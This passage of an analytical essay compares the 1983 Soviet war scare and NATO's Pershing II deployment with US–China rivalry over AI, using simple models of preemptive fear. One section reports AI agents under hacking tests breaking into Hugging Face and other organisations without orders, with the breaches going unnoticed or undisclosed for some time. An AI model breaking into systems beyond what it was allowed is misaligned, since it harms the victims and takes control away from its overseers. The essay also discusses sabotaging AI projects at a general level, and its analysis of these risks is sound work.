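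Some Soviet commanders may also have considered a preventive attack. Gyula Horn, Hungary's last communist foreign minister, claimed that Soviet marshals who had been drinking vodka openly advocated attacking the West "before the imperialists gain superiority in every sphere". Horn first heard the story from a Soviet party official, and such talk may never have led to a plan. The remark also concerned superiority in general, which NATO's 572 missiles could not have brought about by themselves.

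Without the NATO deployment, the Soviet Union would probably still have had a RYaN programme, a shoot-to-kill order in the Far East and an anxious General Staff. It would have had much less reason to fear losing its leaders within ten minutes. The deployment would have accounted for more of the danger in a real crisis after 1983 than it did during Able Archer, when no Pershing II was ready to fire.

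### The burglar and the bars on the window

The American economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling studied how fear of attack can grow even when nobody wants a war. Sethi (2012), in *reciprocal fear and castle doctrine*, reproduces a well-known illustration of the problem. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would gladly let him. But either may fire to be safe, because he thinks the other is about to shoot or thinks the other expects him to shoot.

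Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could fall into this trap, with small initial fears growing through a "multiplier". As an illustration, suppose each side sees a 1 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. Each then raises its estimate by a fraction *k* of the other's estimate, because a frightened opponent may shoot. Both estimates settle at 1/(1 − *k*) per cent, which is 2 per cent when *k* is 0.5 and 10 per cent when *k* is 0.9.

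If only one side responds to the other's fear, fear stops growing almost at once. With *k* at 0.9 for Moscow and zero for Washington, American fear stays at 1 per cent and Soviet fear reaches only 1.9 per cent. This resembles November 1983, when most American officials did not believe the Soviets were afraid. They therefore had no reason to worry about what frightened Soviet commanders might do, and the American air force left its aircraft unarmed. Their disbelief may have made that week safer, though it later distorted the intelligence estimates. This was luck, because the same disbelief had made the border flights look harmless.

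Schelling's problem arises in a crisis, while the security dilemma develops more slowly, through what states build in peacetime. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts states with people in a city, who can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbors. States seldom have such a harmless means of defense. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its trade, but it could use the same ships to cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies.

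Jervis also cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, or if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would. NATO's ministers did better in 1979, because their offer of talks at least made it possible that neither side would have the missiles.

The missile dispute was a security dilemma only if both sides mainly wanted safety. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, warns that behaviour alone cannot settle this, since a frightened state and a greedy one may do the same hostile things. West Germany mainly wanted safety, but this was only partly true of the Soviet Union. If the SS-20 was a backup in case an air offensive failed, its purpose was at least connected with fear of NATO's weapons. If Moscow wanted to hold Europe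 hostage, as General Danilevich claimed, NATO was responding to an attempt at intimidation.

Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would be satisfied with security but no reassurance can provide it, perhaps because one fears that the other's power is growing too fast. Soviet worry about falling behind in technology looks like this kind, since no promise about missiles in Germany would have given Ogarkov's ministry the computers it lacked. The dispute over the missiles themselves was easier to resolve, and the two governments ended it by treaty within eight years of NATO's decision.

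### When striking first looks better

A simple model shows how a new weapon might change a frightened leader's choice. Suppose he believes there is a chance *p* that an enemy attack is imminent. If he waits, his country loses *L* if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't. If he strikes first, his country loses *S* either way, because some enemy weapons survive and hit back.

The expected loss from waiting is *p × L*, and the loss from striking is *S*. Preemption looks better when *p × L* is greater than *S*, or:

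*p > S / L*

Suppose a leader expects a loss of 80 if he strikes first (*S*), 100 if he waits and is attacked (*L*), and none if he waits and no attack comes. He should strike only if he thinks an attack is more than 80 per cent likely. Then the enemy acquires a missile that can kill him before he gives an order, which increases *L*. If *L* rises to 160, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, even if the enemy's intentions have not changed.

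| Leader's situation | *S* | *L* | Threshold for striking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new missile | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| The missile makes waiting more costly | 80 | 160 | 50% |
| Many of the missiles would also survive his strike | 120 | 160 | 75% |
| He thinks any nuclear war ruinous | 990 | 1,000 | 99% |
| The same leader after *L* rises by 60 | 990 | 1,060 | 93% |

The third row matters for the Pershing II, which was mobile and hard to find. Such a weapon makes waiting more dangerous but also makes a first strike less useful, and the model does not determine which effect is larger.

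The threshold equals 1 − (*L* − *S*)/*L*, so it depends on the share of the loss that a first strike would avert. A leader who expects to lose nearly everything either way sees little to gain by going first. The increase of 60 in *L* that cut the first leader's threshold by 30 percentage points cuts his by only 6. If 1,000 already represents the loss of everything, *L* cannot rise and his threshold stays at 99 per cent. Most of the Soviet witnesses who remembered great tension in 1983 denied that anyone had expected an imminent attack, so on their evidence *p* was far below even the lowest figure in the table.

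The same arithmetic shows why sensible people might still have armed aircraft. Suppose an alert brings a certain loss of 0.1 but would reduce *L* from 160 to 140 by saving some forces from destruction. The alert is worth ordering if the chance of an attack exceeds 0.1/20, or half of 1 per cent. A commander who puts the chance at 1 per cent should therefore order the alert but not strike first, since striking would mean accepting a certain loss of 80 to avoid an expected loss of 1.6. The Soviet air force did something close to this. An alert can also start trouble, because the other side sees it and may raise its own *p*.

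The size of *L* depends partly on policy. Jervis points out that states that can survive a surprise attack need not act at the first ambiguous sign of menace. Perimeter, the Soviet back-up command system, later made waiting safer in this way. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that a country could take measures against surprise attack without giving up its national military policy. Rivals could arm and still help each other avoid a panic. The Geneva missile talks were mostly about how many missiles each side could have, not about how to prevent such a panic.

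### What NATO got for the risk

The first gain was that the alliance held together. Moscow had spent years trying to frighten Western European voters out of accepting the missiles, and it failed. Fischer notes that the West valued the Pershing II more as a sign of American commitment than for what it could destroy. By that standard, the missile succeeded as soon as it arrived. But the deployment did serious political damage at home. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles, and the West German Social Democrats turned against a plan that their chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had helped bring about. The Dutch put off their decision for so long that they never received any missiles.

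The deployment at first ended the talks it was supposed to help. Soviet negotiators walked out of Geneva in November 1983, and Moscow said it would not return while the new missiles remained. In January 1985 it agreed to new talks with the missiles still in place. Mikhail Gorbachev's leadership cannot explain this change, because he did not succeed Konstantin Chernenko as General Secretary until March. Reagan's planned missile shield may have influenced Moscow as much as the Pershing II did, since Moscow badly wanted to negotiate about weapons in space.

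Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and allowed each side's inspectors to verify the other's compliance. By mid-1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, including every SS-20.

Supporters of the deployment have a strong case that it produced this result. When Reagan proposed abolishing the intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, NATO's new missiles were still only planned, and Moscow refused to give up its existing ones in exchange. It accepted after the American missiles were deployed, and it gave up more than twice as many as the United States did. Gorbachev later condemned the SS-20 deployment as a reckless mistake by his predecessors and regarded the Pershing II as a serious danger to his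 country. If he was right to want the Pershing II removed, the deployment had given Moscow a good reason to make concessions.

Those who credit Gorbachev can point out that Andropov and Chernenko faced the same missiles and responded by moving more Soviet missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Gorbachev also made concessions where NATO had deployed nothing new. He paused nuclear tests, withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, and in 1988 announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men. In October 1986 he refused to sign a missile agreement unless Reagan restricted the shield. He dropped that condition four months later, though Reagan had not given way. A leader so eager to reduce the military burden might have scrapped many SS-20s even without NATO's deployment.

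The two arguments are more compatible than their supporters usually allow. The deployment gave Gorbachev something to obtain in exchange, which helps explain why the result was a treaty that bound both sides. It does not explain why a Soviet leader wanted to make the exchange in 1987 when none had in 1984. That matters in judging the 1979 decision, because NATO's ministers could not have known about Gorbachev's foreign policy. They expected the prospect of missiles to bring an agreement before any arrived, but it didn't. The treaty also removed the Pershing II, so part of what it achieved was to undo a danger that NATO had added.

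NATO might have had most of the gain with less risk. In July 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart Yuli Kvitsinsky sketched a compromise on a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe, and the American ones would carry only slow cruise missiles, not the Pershing II. Both governments rejected the idea. It would have left the Soviet Union with some SS-20s, which the 1987 INF Treaty eliminated, but it would have kept American missiles in Europe without the Pershing II, which threatened to kill the Soviet leaders before they could decide how to respond.

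### Did the scare change Reagan's mind?

Some writers credit the war scare itself with a benefit, which is that it may have frightened Reagan into a more conciliatory approach to the Soviet Union. On 16 January 1984, ten months after calling the country an evil empire, he gave a conciliatory speech about the need for dialogue.

The best evidence that Soviet fear influenced Reagan is his diary entry of 18 November 1983, in which he wrote that he wanted to reassure Moscow. In the passage that the National Security Archive (2015) quotes, he also recorded a talk with his secretary of state, George Shultz, about a small group of experts who would help open channels to the Soviets. He had no reason to pretend in his own diary. But the passage does not mention Able Archer, and his intelligence briefs had not reported the Soviet reaction to it, so he seems to have been responding to a general impression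 of Soviet fear.

Writers often quote Reagan's remark that the events were "really scary" alongside the diary entry, but he made it after reading Casey's memorandum of June 1984, five months after the speech. Even towards the end of the scare, he was unsure what to believe and asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or were only huffing and puffing.

Robert McFarlane denied that the scare had changed the policy. According to a memorandum of December 1988 in the State Department's volume, he said that Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second, and that the January speech was "a natural step in a long-planned shift of policy". But the speech came a year before the second term began, and a former adviser would naturally prefer to remember the shift as planned rather than prompted by fear. McFarlane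 also gave a rather different impression in a 1991 book by the journalist Don Oberdorfer, which Fischer quotes. In that account, Reagan became unusually grave after reading a report on Soviet attitudes and called the fear "something to think about".

Other pressures also pushed Reagan toward a softer approach. Margaret Thatcher had called for one in a Washington speech on 29 September 1983, before Able Archer. Fischer mostly credits the coming election, because polls showed that Reagan's anti-Soviet talk was his greatest weakness with voters. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, wrote in January 1984 that Moscow was not overly nervous about an immediate clash. An adviser would be unlikely to write that if panic about a near miss lay behind Reagan's speech.

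The scare probably helped persuade Reagan that the Soviets needed reassurance, and had less influence on when he offered it. Torigian notes that Reagan's belief could have mattered even if Miles is right that the danger was a myth, and compares it to Khrushchev's mistaken belief that his nuclear threats had settled the Suez crisis. Either way, NATO can't claim the change in Reagan as a gain from the deployment, because nobody had planned to frighten Soviet leaders so badly that an American president would feel obliged to calm them down.

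### A risk that nobody entered in the accounts

NATO's planners in 1979 did not estimate the probability Moscow would assign to a NATO attack, *p* in the model. They knew that NATO did not intend to attack, so they hardly discussed what would follow if Moscow believed otherwise.

American observers later made the same omission. Fischer writes in his classified article that they refused to believe Soviet leaders could see the United States as the aggressor, because they could not imagine it in that role. To them, Reagan was not Hitler, and America did not carry out Pearl Harbors. In a passage that the National Security Archive quotes, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called it an "especially grave error" to assume that the Kremlin would believe the United States was not an aggressor merely because Americans knew it.

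Secrecy made the danger even harder to see. Fischer found that the intelligence analysts who had to explain Soviet behaviour had not been told about the flights along Soviet borders, which might have helped provoke it. Fred Iklé, a former Pentagon official, recalled that "nothing was written down" about the flights, so that there would be no paper trail.

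## Whether an American lead in AI could cause the same fear in Beijing

In 2026 the United States leads China in the most powerful AI systems and wants to stay ahead, while the two governments have agreed to hold talks about the technology. Each part of the Soviet alarm of 1983 has a possible counterpart in this rivalry, though the evidence for some of these counterparts is thin.

| In 1983 | Possible counterpart for Beijing | Evidence by late 2026 |
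|---|---|---|
| The Pershing II, which threatened Soviet command | AI that finds hidden missiles, breaks into command systems or runs a missile shield | Mostly conjecture |
| A belief that the Soviet Union was losing | A belief that whoever builds superhuman AI first will dominate | Common in Washington, weaker in Beijing |
| RYaN | Chinese spying on American AI laboratories | Very likely, but outsiders do not know how Beijing assesses the results |
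| Able Archer 83 | An AI agent that breaks into a network without orders | Several real cases, none known to have alarmed Beijing |
| American confidence that Moscow knew its intentions | American talk of AI "dominance" as something harmless | Plenty of talk, with an uncertain effect in Beijing |

Writers on the subject use two terms loosely. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Much of the fear concerns who will reach them first, although no agreed test exists for either.

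### Finding missiles and breaking into command systems

China has a smaller nuclear force than the United States, so it has to worry about how many of its missiles would survive a first strike. Some of them escape detection by moving around on land or at sea. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that AI could take this protection away. They imagine software that pinpoints every mobile launcher, a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, and a missile defence that stops whatever survives. (Dan Hendrycks is a researcher on AI safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.)

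Part of this already works. Software can recognise objects in photographs, so it can help analysts search satellite images for launchers. Knowing where every launcher is at the same moment is much harder. Suppose a country has 100 of them, and the enemy's errors about each one are independent. (The numbers are invented.)

| Chance of knowing where any one launcher is | Chance of knowing where all 100 are |
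|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

An attacker would want far better odds than 37 per cent, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. But a 37 per cent chance of losing all its launchers would terrify the country that owned them, so a tracking system much too poor to tempt an attacker could still frighten its target. In 2018 Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* reported a similar worry from a working group at RAND, an American research institute, that faster analysis of sensor data might shake countries' confidence in their nuclear forces.

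The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will ever make a disarming strike safe. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, he argues that a huge number of things would have to go right the first time, in an operation nobody could test. The defender can also use decoys, or choose routes by coin toss, which no computer can predict. Fearon applies the same reasoning to missile defence, and adds that a country facing a perfect shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's territory in advance. That might preserve deterrence, but the discovery of one such device would probably cause a worse crisis than Able Archer. He accepts that a race to restore the ability to retaliate would also be dangerous.

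A cyberattack that disabled nuclear command would be a decapitating strike without a missile. The public evidence that one could succeed is weak. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that cyber weapons have almost always been used tactically, partly because attackers could not predict their effects and could not assemble enough experts. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could plausibly ease the shortage of experts. They would reduce the uncertainty less, since an attacker still could not rehearse on the real Chinese system. Fearon proposes cutting command networks off from all others, but he admits he has no answer if AI could manipulate the people who work inside them.

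AI could also change how a country detects an attack. CISS's *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), a podcast from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes AI as increasingly part of early-warning systems and command links. It asks whether shorter decision cycles will raise the risk of miscalculation. There is good reason to think they might, because designers have no real nuclear missile attack on which to train or test warning software and must rely on simulations. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Software would take the number of missiles into account in this way only if someone had thought to build that in.

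Some Chinese scholars have been as sceptical as Fearon. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, a study of AI's effect on warfare, Jia and Wang (2020) concluded that AI would strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence without disturbing the stability that rests on nuclear weapons. They treated AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules, which does not describe the agents of 2026 well. Even so, their argument suggests that Chinese experts need not see every advance in American AI as a threat to China's deterrent.

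The AI capability that might frighten Beijing is therefore much less clearly defined than the Pershing II was. Soviet officers overestimated the missile's range, but it existed and had a delivery date. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress toward it. If he is right, Chinese leaders could be frightened by a capability that does not exist and may be impossible to build.

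### Fear of attack and fear of lasting inferiority

Chinese scholars who write about American AI policy mostly worry that China will fall behind, not that it will be attacked. A government with that worry has years to build, spy, bargain or, at worst, start a preventive war, whereas one that expects an attack may arm its aircraft the same night.

Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, accuse Washington of aggressively adding AI to its arsenal, and of extending it from conventional to nuclear weapons, to keep its military superiority. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, writes that the United States is speeding up military AI to preserve its advantages on future battlefields. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, adds that China also attaches great importance to AI in national defence. These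 scholars say Washington wants to stay superior, which is a much weaker charge than preparing a surprise attack.

Chinese military writers have their own debate about how AI changes war. *Chinese Perspectives on AI, Military Applications, and the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (Yuan, 2026) cites a 2024 journal article whose title includes the claim that military AI "Reshapes the Offense-Defense Balance of Modern Warfare". Officers who concluded that AI favoured the attacker would have more reason to worry about who moved first in a crisis.

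The complaints about technology policy are more specific. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington moved from restricting particular products to restricting the whole chain behind advanced Chinese AI, from chip design to model training. American officials had promised a "small yard" of restricted technologies with a high fence around it, but the essay says the range of restricted technologies kept growing. It says the aim shifted in Trump's second term towards dominance over the world's AI ecosystem. *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power") (Cai and Wang, 2026) describes AI as a core variable in national competitiveness and cites research that found American strategy becoming more confrontational and less focused on governance.

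Andropov similarly feared that the United States could defeat the Soviet Union without a war. A Chinese leader could fear that an American lead in chips and AI would do the same to China, and bitterly oppose American policy, without ever expecting a missile attack.

The expectation of losing seems weaker in China than it was in Moscow. Marshal Ogarkov thought the Soviet Union could not match American weapons "for a generation or two". Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong and two co-authors, whose paper the South China Morning Post reported, think Beijing could end American dominance in AI within 10 to 20 years, though they accept that the American lead has a "deterrent and delaying effect" for now. Ogarkov's period is not very different, but he was describing how long his country would remain behind. Li and his co-authors were describing when China might catch up, and a country that expects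 its position to improve has a reason to wait.

Other Chinese writers think having the most powerful model may not decide the contest. Caixin Global's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026) describes America as trying to dominate frontier technology, while China uses its factories and huge home market to spread applications quickly. According to a summary of *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng expects the decisive contest to take place in third countries, where China can offer cheap, open models. Mazarr writes in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese official opinion agree with this picture, and that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching.

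This evidence is limited because scholars who publish under Chinese censorship, sometimes in English for foreign readers, may not reveal what their leaders fear. Soviet public statements were also a poor guide in 1983, though they tended to exaggerate Soviet fears because Moscow wanted to frighten Western voters. Beijing may prefer to hide its fears, since admitting that an American breakthrough could disarm China would make Chinese threats less convincing and might encourage Washington to try harder.

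Suspicion of American motives could also damage negotiations. An early 2026 opinion piece in Huanqiu, the Chinese-language *Global Times*, accused Washington of supporting arms control only to restrict others while developing its own forces. It traced American efforts to escape mutual deterrence back to Reagan's missile shield. The piece discussed nuclear treaties, not AI, but readers who accepted its argument would have little reason to trust an American offer to limit AI if Washington also promised to stay ahead.

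### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the belief that time is running out will lead states to attack one another's AI projects. They argue that a country trying to build superintelligence first may lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and acquire weapons that put every rival at its mercy. Either way, rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

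A state trying to stop a rival from monopolising AI would begin with espionage. Next might come covert sabotage, with hackers or bribed employees corrupting the data or software so that the finished system performs badly. If that failed, the state could openly attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling or power, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists by default and could be stable if both sides understood it, because a government that expected sabotage would not attempt a monopoly.

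These would be preventive attacks, since the rival need not be planning any attack of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before it could produce a bomb. Beijing is unlikely to have forgotten this precedent.

Mazarr objects that the scheme reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas sabotage-based deterrence requires both to stand ready to strike first. He also doubts that the threat could be carried out, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. And a government that got far enough ahead before the attack might be able to prevent it. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of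 AI terror". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had used the image of a hair trigger to describe 1983.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, breaks the argument into three claims: that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence, that it would resort to sabotage to prevent this, and that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. If Mazarr is right about what Chinese experts believe, even the first claim does not yet hold, so the stand-off that Hendrycks and colleagues describe cannot be restraining anyone much.

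In the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three scenarios and judged war unlikely in all of them. They found preventive war relatively more likely from a country trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from a rival trying to stop it from gaining one, though the reverse is usually assumed. If the United States reached AGI first, Chinese leaders would have to consider the possibility of an American attack on their laboratories, and their fear would have some basis.

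Believing that a lead in AI would be decisive can make people more aggressive, even in an exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes American exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured stronger responses. Their proposals would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. No comparable Chinese exercises are public, but nothing suggests that Chinese officials with the same belief would be calmer.

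### Counting chips instead of lit windows

To sabotage a rival at the right moment, a government has to know how close the rival is. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. He gives four reasons:

- **Spies would watch the wrong things.** Chips, computing power and data centres are easier to count than new ideas. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed less computing power than its rivals.
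- **Progress may come too fast.** A laboratory might achieve a breakthrough before foreign intelligence had understood the previous one.
- **Many laboratories do the work.** Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States, some of them with several sites.
- **Spying can itself cause trouble.** The same access that reveals how far a rival has got also allows a spy to steal the technology, so the rival may treat any intrusion as theft.

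Arnold worries that a government may miss a real breakthrough or see one that has not happened. In his example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington sees the stockpiling and wrongly concludes that China is racing towards superintelligence, which might lead to an attack.

False alarms add up quickly when there is much to watch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese intelligence reviews each of 12 American laboratories every month, and each review has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting that a breakthrough is near. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year's 144 reviews is 1 − 0.99^144, or 76 per cent. An analyst who asks for a second opinion will usually catch the mistake, but one who has promised his superiors early warning may be reluctant to wait for one.

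A chip order usually has an innocent explanation, as does a lit window at the Ministry of Defence in London. American AI companies also have commercial reasons to describe each new model as a historic advance. But there is no public evidence that Beijing presses its officers abroad for alarming reports the way the KGB did. Arnold considers it safe to assume that China follows American progress, but that alone is not evidence of fear.

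Beijing may also be better informed than the KGB was. Arnold calls security at American laboratories "shockingly lax". This worries him, but well-informed spies can reassure their governments. Rainer Rupp, the East German agent at NATO headquarters, could report during Able Archer that he saw no preparations for war. If American companies shut Chinese spies out, as they have good reason to do, Beijing will have to rely more on satellite photographs and rumours.

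Arnold also describes how suspicion could escalate. Each government expects the other to attack if it thinks a breakthrough is close, so each concludes that it should attack first. This is Schelling's problem of the burglar and the householder, except that neither side can tell whether the other has a gun. In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster but more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Openness would reduce the number of false alarms, however, and it does not require speed.

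### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, concluded that a large group of its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills. It reached this conclusion about a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Later that month OpenAI's competitor Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

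So for days or months after American software had skillfully broken into someone's systems, its owners either did not know or did not say so. No government had ordered these attacks. But suppose the next victim were a Chinese power company or military contractor. Its investigators would find an attacker that worked around the clock from American servers and did not ask for money. They would reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency. Washington would deny it, perhaps before learning the truth, but Beijing would expect the same denial if Washington had ordered the attack.

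Such an accident differs from Able Archer because nobody can announce it in advance, whereas NATO knew about its own exercise and could have told Moscow more about it. The victim may also learn of the accident before the people responsible do, so the first official American statement could be sincere but wrong.

Sabotage-based deterrence would make such an accident harder to explain. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states improve their ability to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, and point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide the damage. That unpredictability can also lead a nervous government to mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage. A Chinese laboratory whose expensive model turned out badly, and which found traces of an American agent on its network, would have two pieces of evidence for an attack that never took place. Hendrycks and colleagues see part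 of this danger, since they warn that AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace and want both sides to agree on what each step of escalation means.

The intrusions disclosed so far do not show that such a crisis is likely. The companies admitted them, the damage was limited, and no evidence has emerged that Beijing took any of them for an American state operation. The Korean airliner may be a better comparison than Able Archer, because Soviet forces shot it down without thinking that a war had begun. Beijing could similarly misread an intrusion and counterattack against an American company or power station, even if no one there expected a first strike.

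Now that agents have escaped from tests, a government could also deliberately attack a rival and blame a malfunctioning AI. Each real accident makes that excuse more believable, but false uses of it would make rivals less likely to believe a government whose AI really had malfunctioned.

### "We're leading everybody"

American leaders have described their aims in AI in terms of winning. The White House called its national AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Its legislative framework of March 2026, quoted by Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of new AI models because he thought it might get in the way. "We're leading China," he told reporters. "We're leading everybody."

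These remarks were addressed mainly to Americans. The March framework argued against state laws that might slow AI companies down, and in May Trump was explaining why he had not signed an order. Reagan likewise gave his "evil empire" speech to evangelical Christians in Florida. Foreign governments still read such speeches and have to guess how much is meant for them. *Beyond the AI Race* (Xiao, 2026) observes that the language of a "race" has become a defining feature of how the two countries discuss AI.

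Americans who talk of dominance may mean sales, scientific prestige and protection against a Chinese lead, but a reader in Beijing can find other meanings in American writing. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They mean this as a warning, and they oppose a congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, partly because it would provoke China. But a Chinese official could reasonably note that an American government commission made the proposal.

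Mueller writes that the United States should want the world to regard American leadership in AI, and even a monopoly on AGI, "with warm enthusiasm". He concedes that this is an ambitious hope in China's case. In 1983 American officials assumed that their peaceful intentions were obvious. Some people who write about AI have noticed that American intentions may not look peaceful to others, but this has not yet changed how the White House speaks.

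### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a missile with a ten-minute flight time, a laboratory breakthrough in AI would have to lead to new weapons, factories and trained units before it could threaten China's nuclear forces. Mueller, writing in September 2025, did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought it would then take more than a few years to spread through armies and economies. Brundage expected faster progress, forecasting in the same collection that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and Arnold considers a leap to superintelligence within days or hours possible. Unless such a leap happens, Chinese leaders would have months or years to check an alarming report, so in the model of preemption they would lose little by waiting. The main exception is a cyberattack on command systems, which could take effect without warning.

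AI is also mostly a civilian technology. NATO's 108 Pershing II missiles were recognisable as weapons and had no other use, whereas the same AI model can write software for a bank or plan an attack on a power grid. AI's spread through the economy makes any single data centre less frightening, and would make a disarming attack on a country's whole AI industry very difficult. It also makes reassurance difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing military and commercial secrets.

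Chinese leaders may doubt that the American lead is worth attacking. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. The American analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI". Many Chinese strategists evidently think the competition depends on more than those two things.

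These differences make a sudden panic over AI much less likely than one over missiles, but they are less reassuring if a crisis is already under way for another reason. Brundage mentions Taiwan, which China claims and which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If Chinese and American forces were on alert there, an American AI agent on the wrong network could cause a failure in Chinese communications, which Chinese commanders might mistake for the start of an attack. Joseph Torigian distinguished the kindling of 1983 from the match. Fear of American AI would probably be part of the kindling for a conflict that an AI accident could then set off.

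### The risk of falling behind

Supporters of a fast American programme make the serious counterargument that slowing down could be more dangerous. Arnold fears that if China gained a monopoly on superintelligence, it could build what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "unshakable totalitarian regime" with worldwide reach. Leading the Future, an American political group backed by the AI industry, argues that regulation would let China gain "global AI superiority". The group's donors would profit from lighter rules, but its argument could still be right.

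War could also become more likely if the United States fell behind. Mazarr opposes threats of sabotage but wants the United States to keep investing enough to avoid a decisive disadvantage. If the American government believed it was about to lose everything, it might take the desperate measures that Hendrycks and colleagues expect of China. By that reasoning, a steady and roughly equal competition is safer than a large lead for either country.

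This reply supports keeping up, and perhaps a modest lead, but not dominance. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the assumption behind seeking dominance, that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. Another RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), recommends making American AI harder to disable and preparing to counter whatever weapons an adversary develops with AI, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. Such defences would be expensive, and Beijing might suspect that they were meant to protect an American bid for monopoly. But they would make the United States less dependent on guessing correctly who was ahead.

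In 1979 NATO's ministers also had reason to fear falling behind, but they settled on 572 missiles and offered to negotiate that number down. "Dominance" in AI has no such number, so Beijing cannot tell how large a lead Washington would consider enough, and Washington may not know either.

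## Safeguards adopted after 1983 and their counterparts for AI

Between 1984 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements that gave each government ways to tell the other what its forces were doing, or to check what the other claimed. These agreements did not abolish any weapons.

| Measure | What it provides | Problem of 1983 it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Improved hotline, July 1984 | A fax link between the two capitals, able to carry maps and pictures | Neither side explained activity that alarmed the other |
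| Stockholm Document, September 1986 | 42 days' notice of exercises with 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, observers at those with 17,000 troops, and inspections on demand | A large exercise could hide an attack |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, September 1987 | An office in each capital, staffed day and night, to exchange notices | Officials had no routine link below the leaders |
| Launch notices, May 1988 | At least 24 hours' warning of any intercontinental or submarine missile launch, with the launch and impact areas | Officers had minutes to decide what a missile was |
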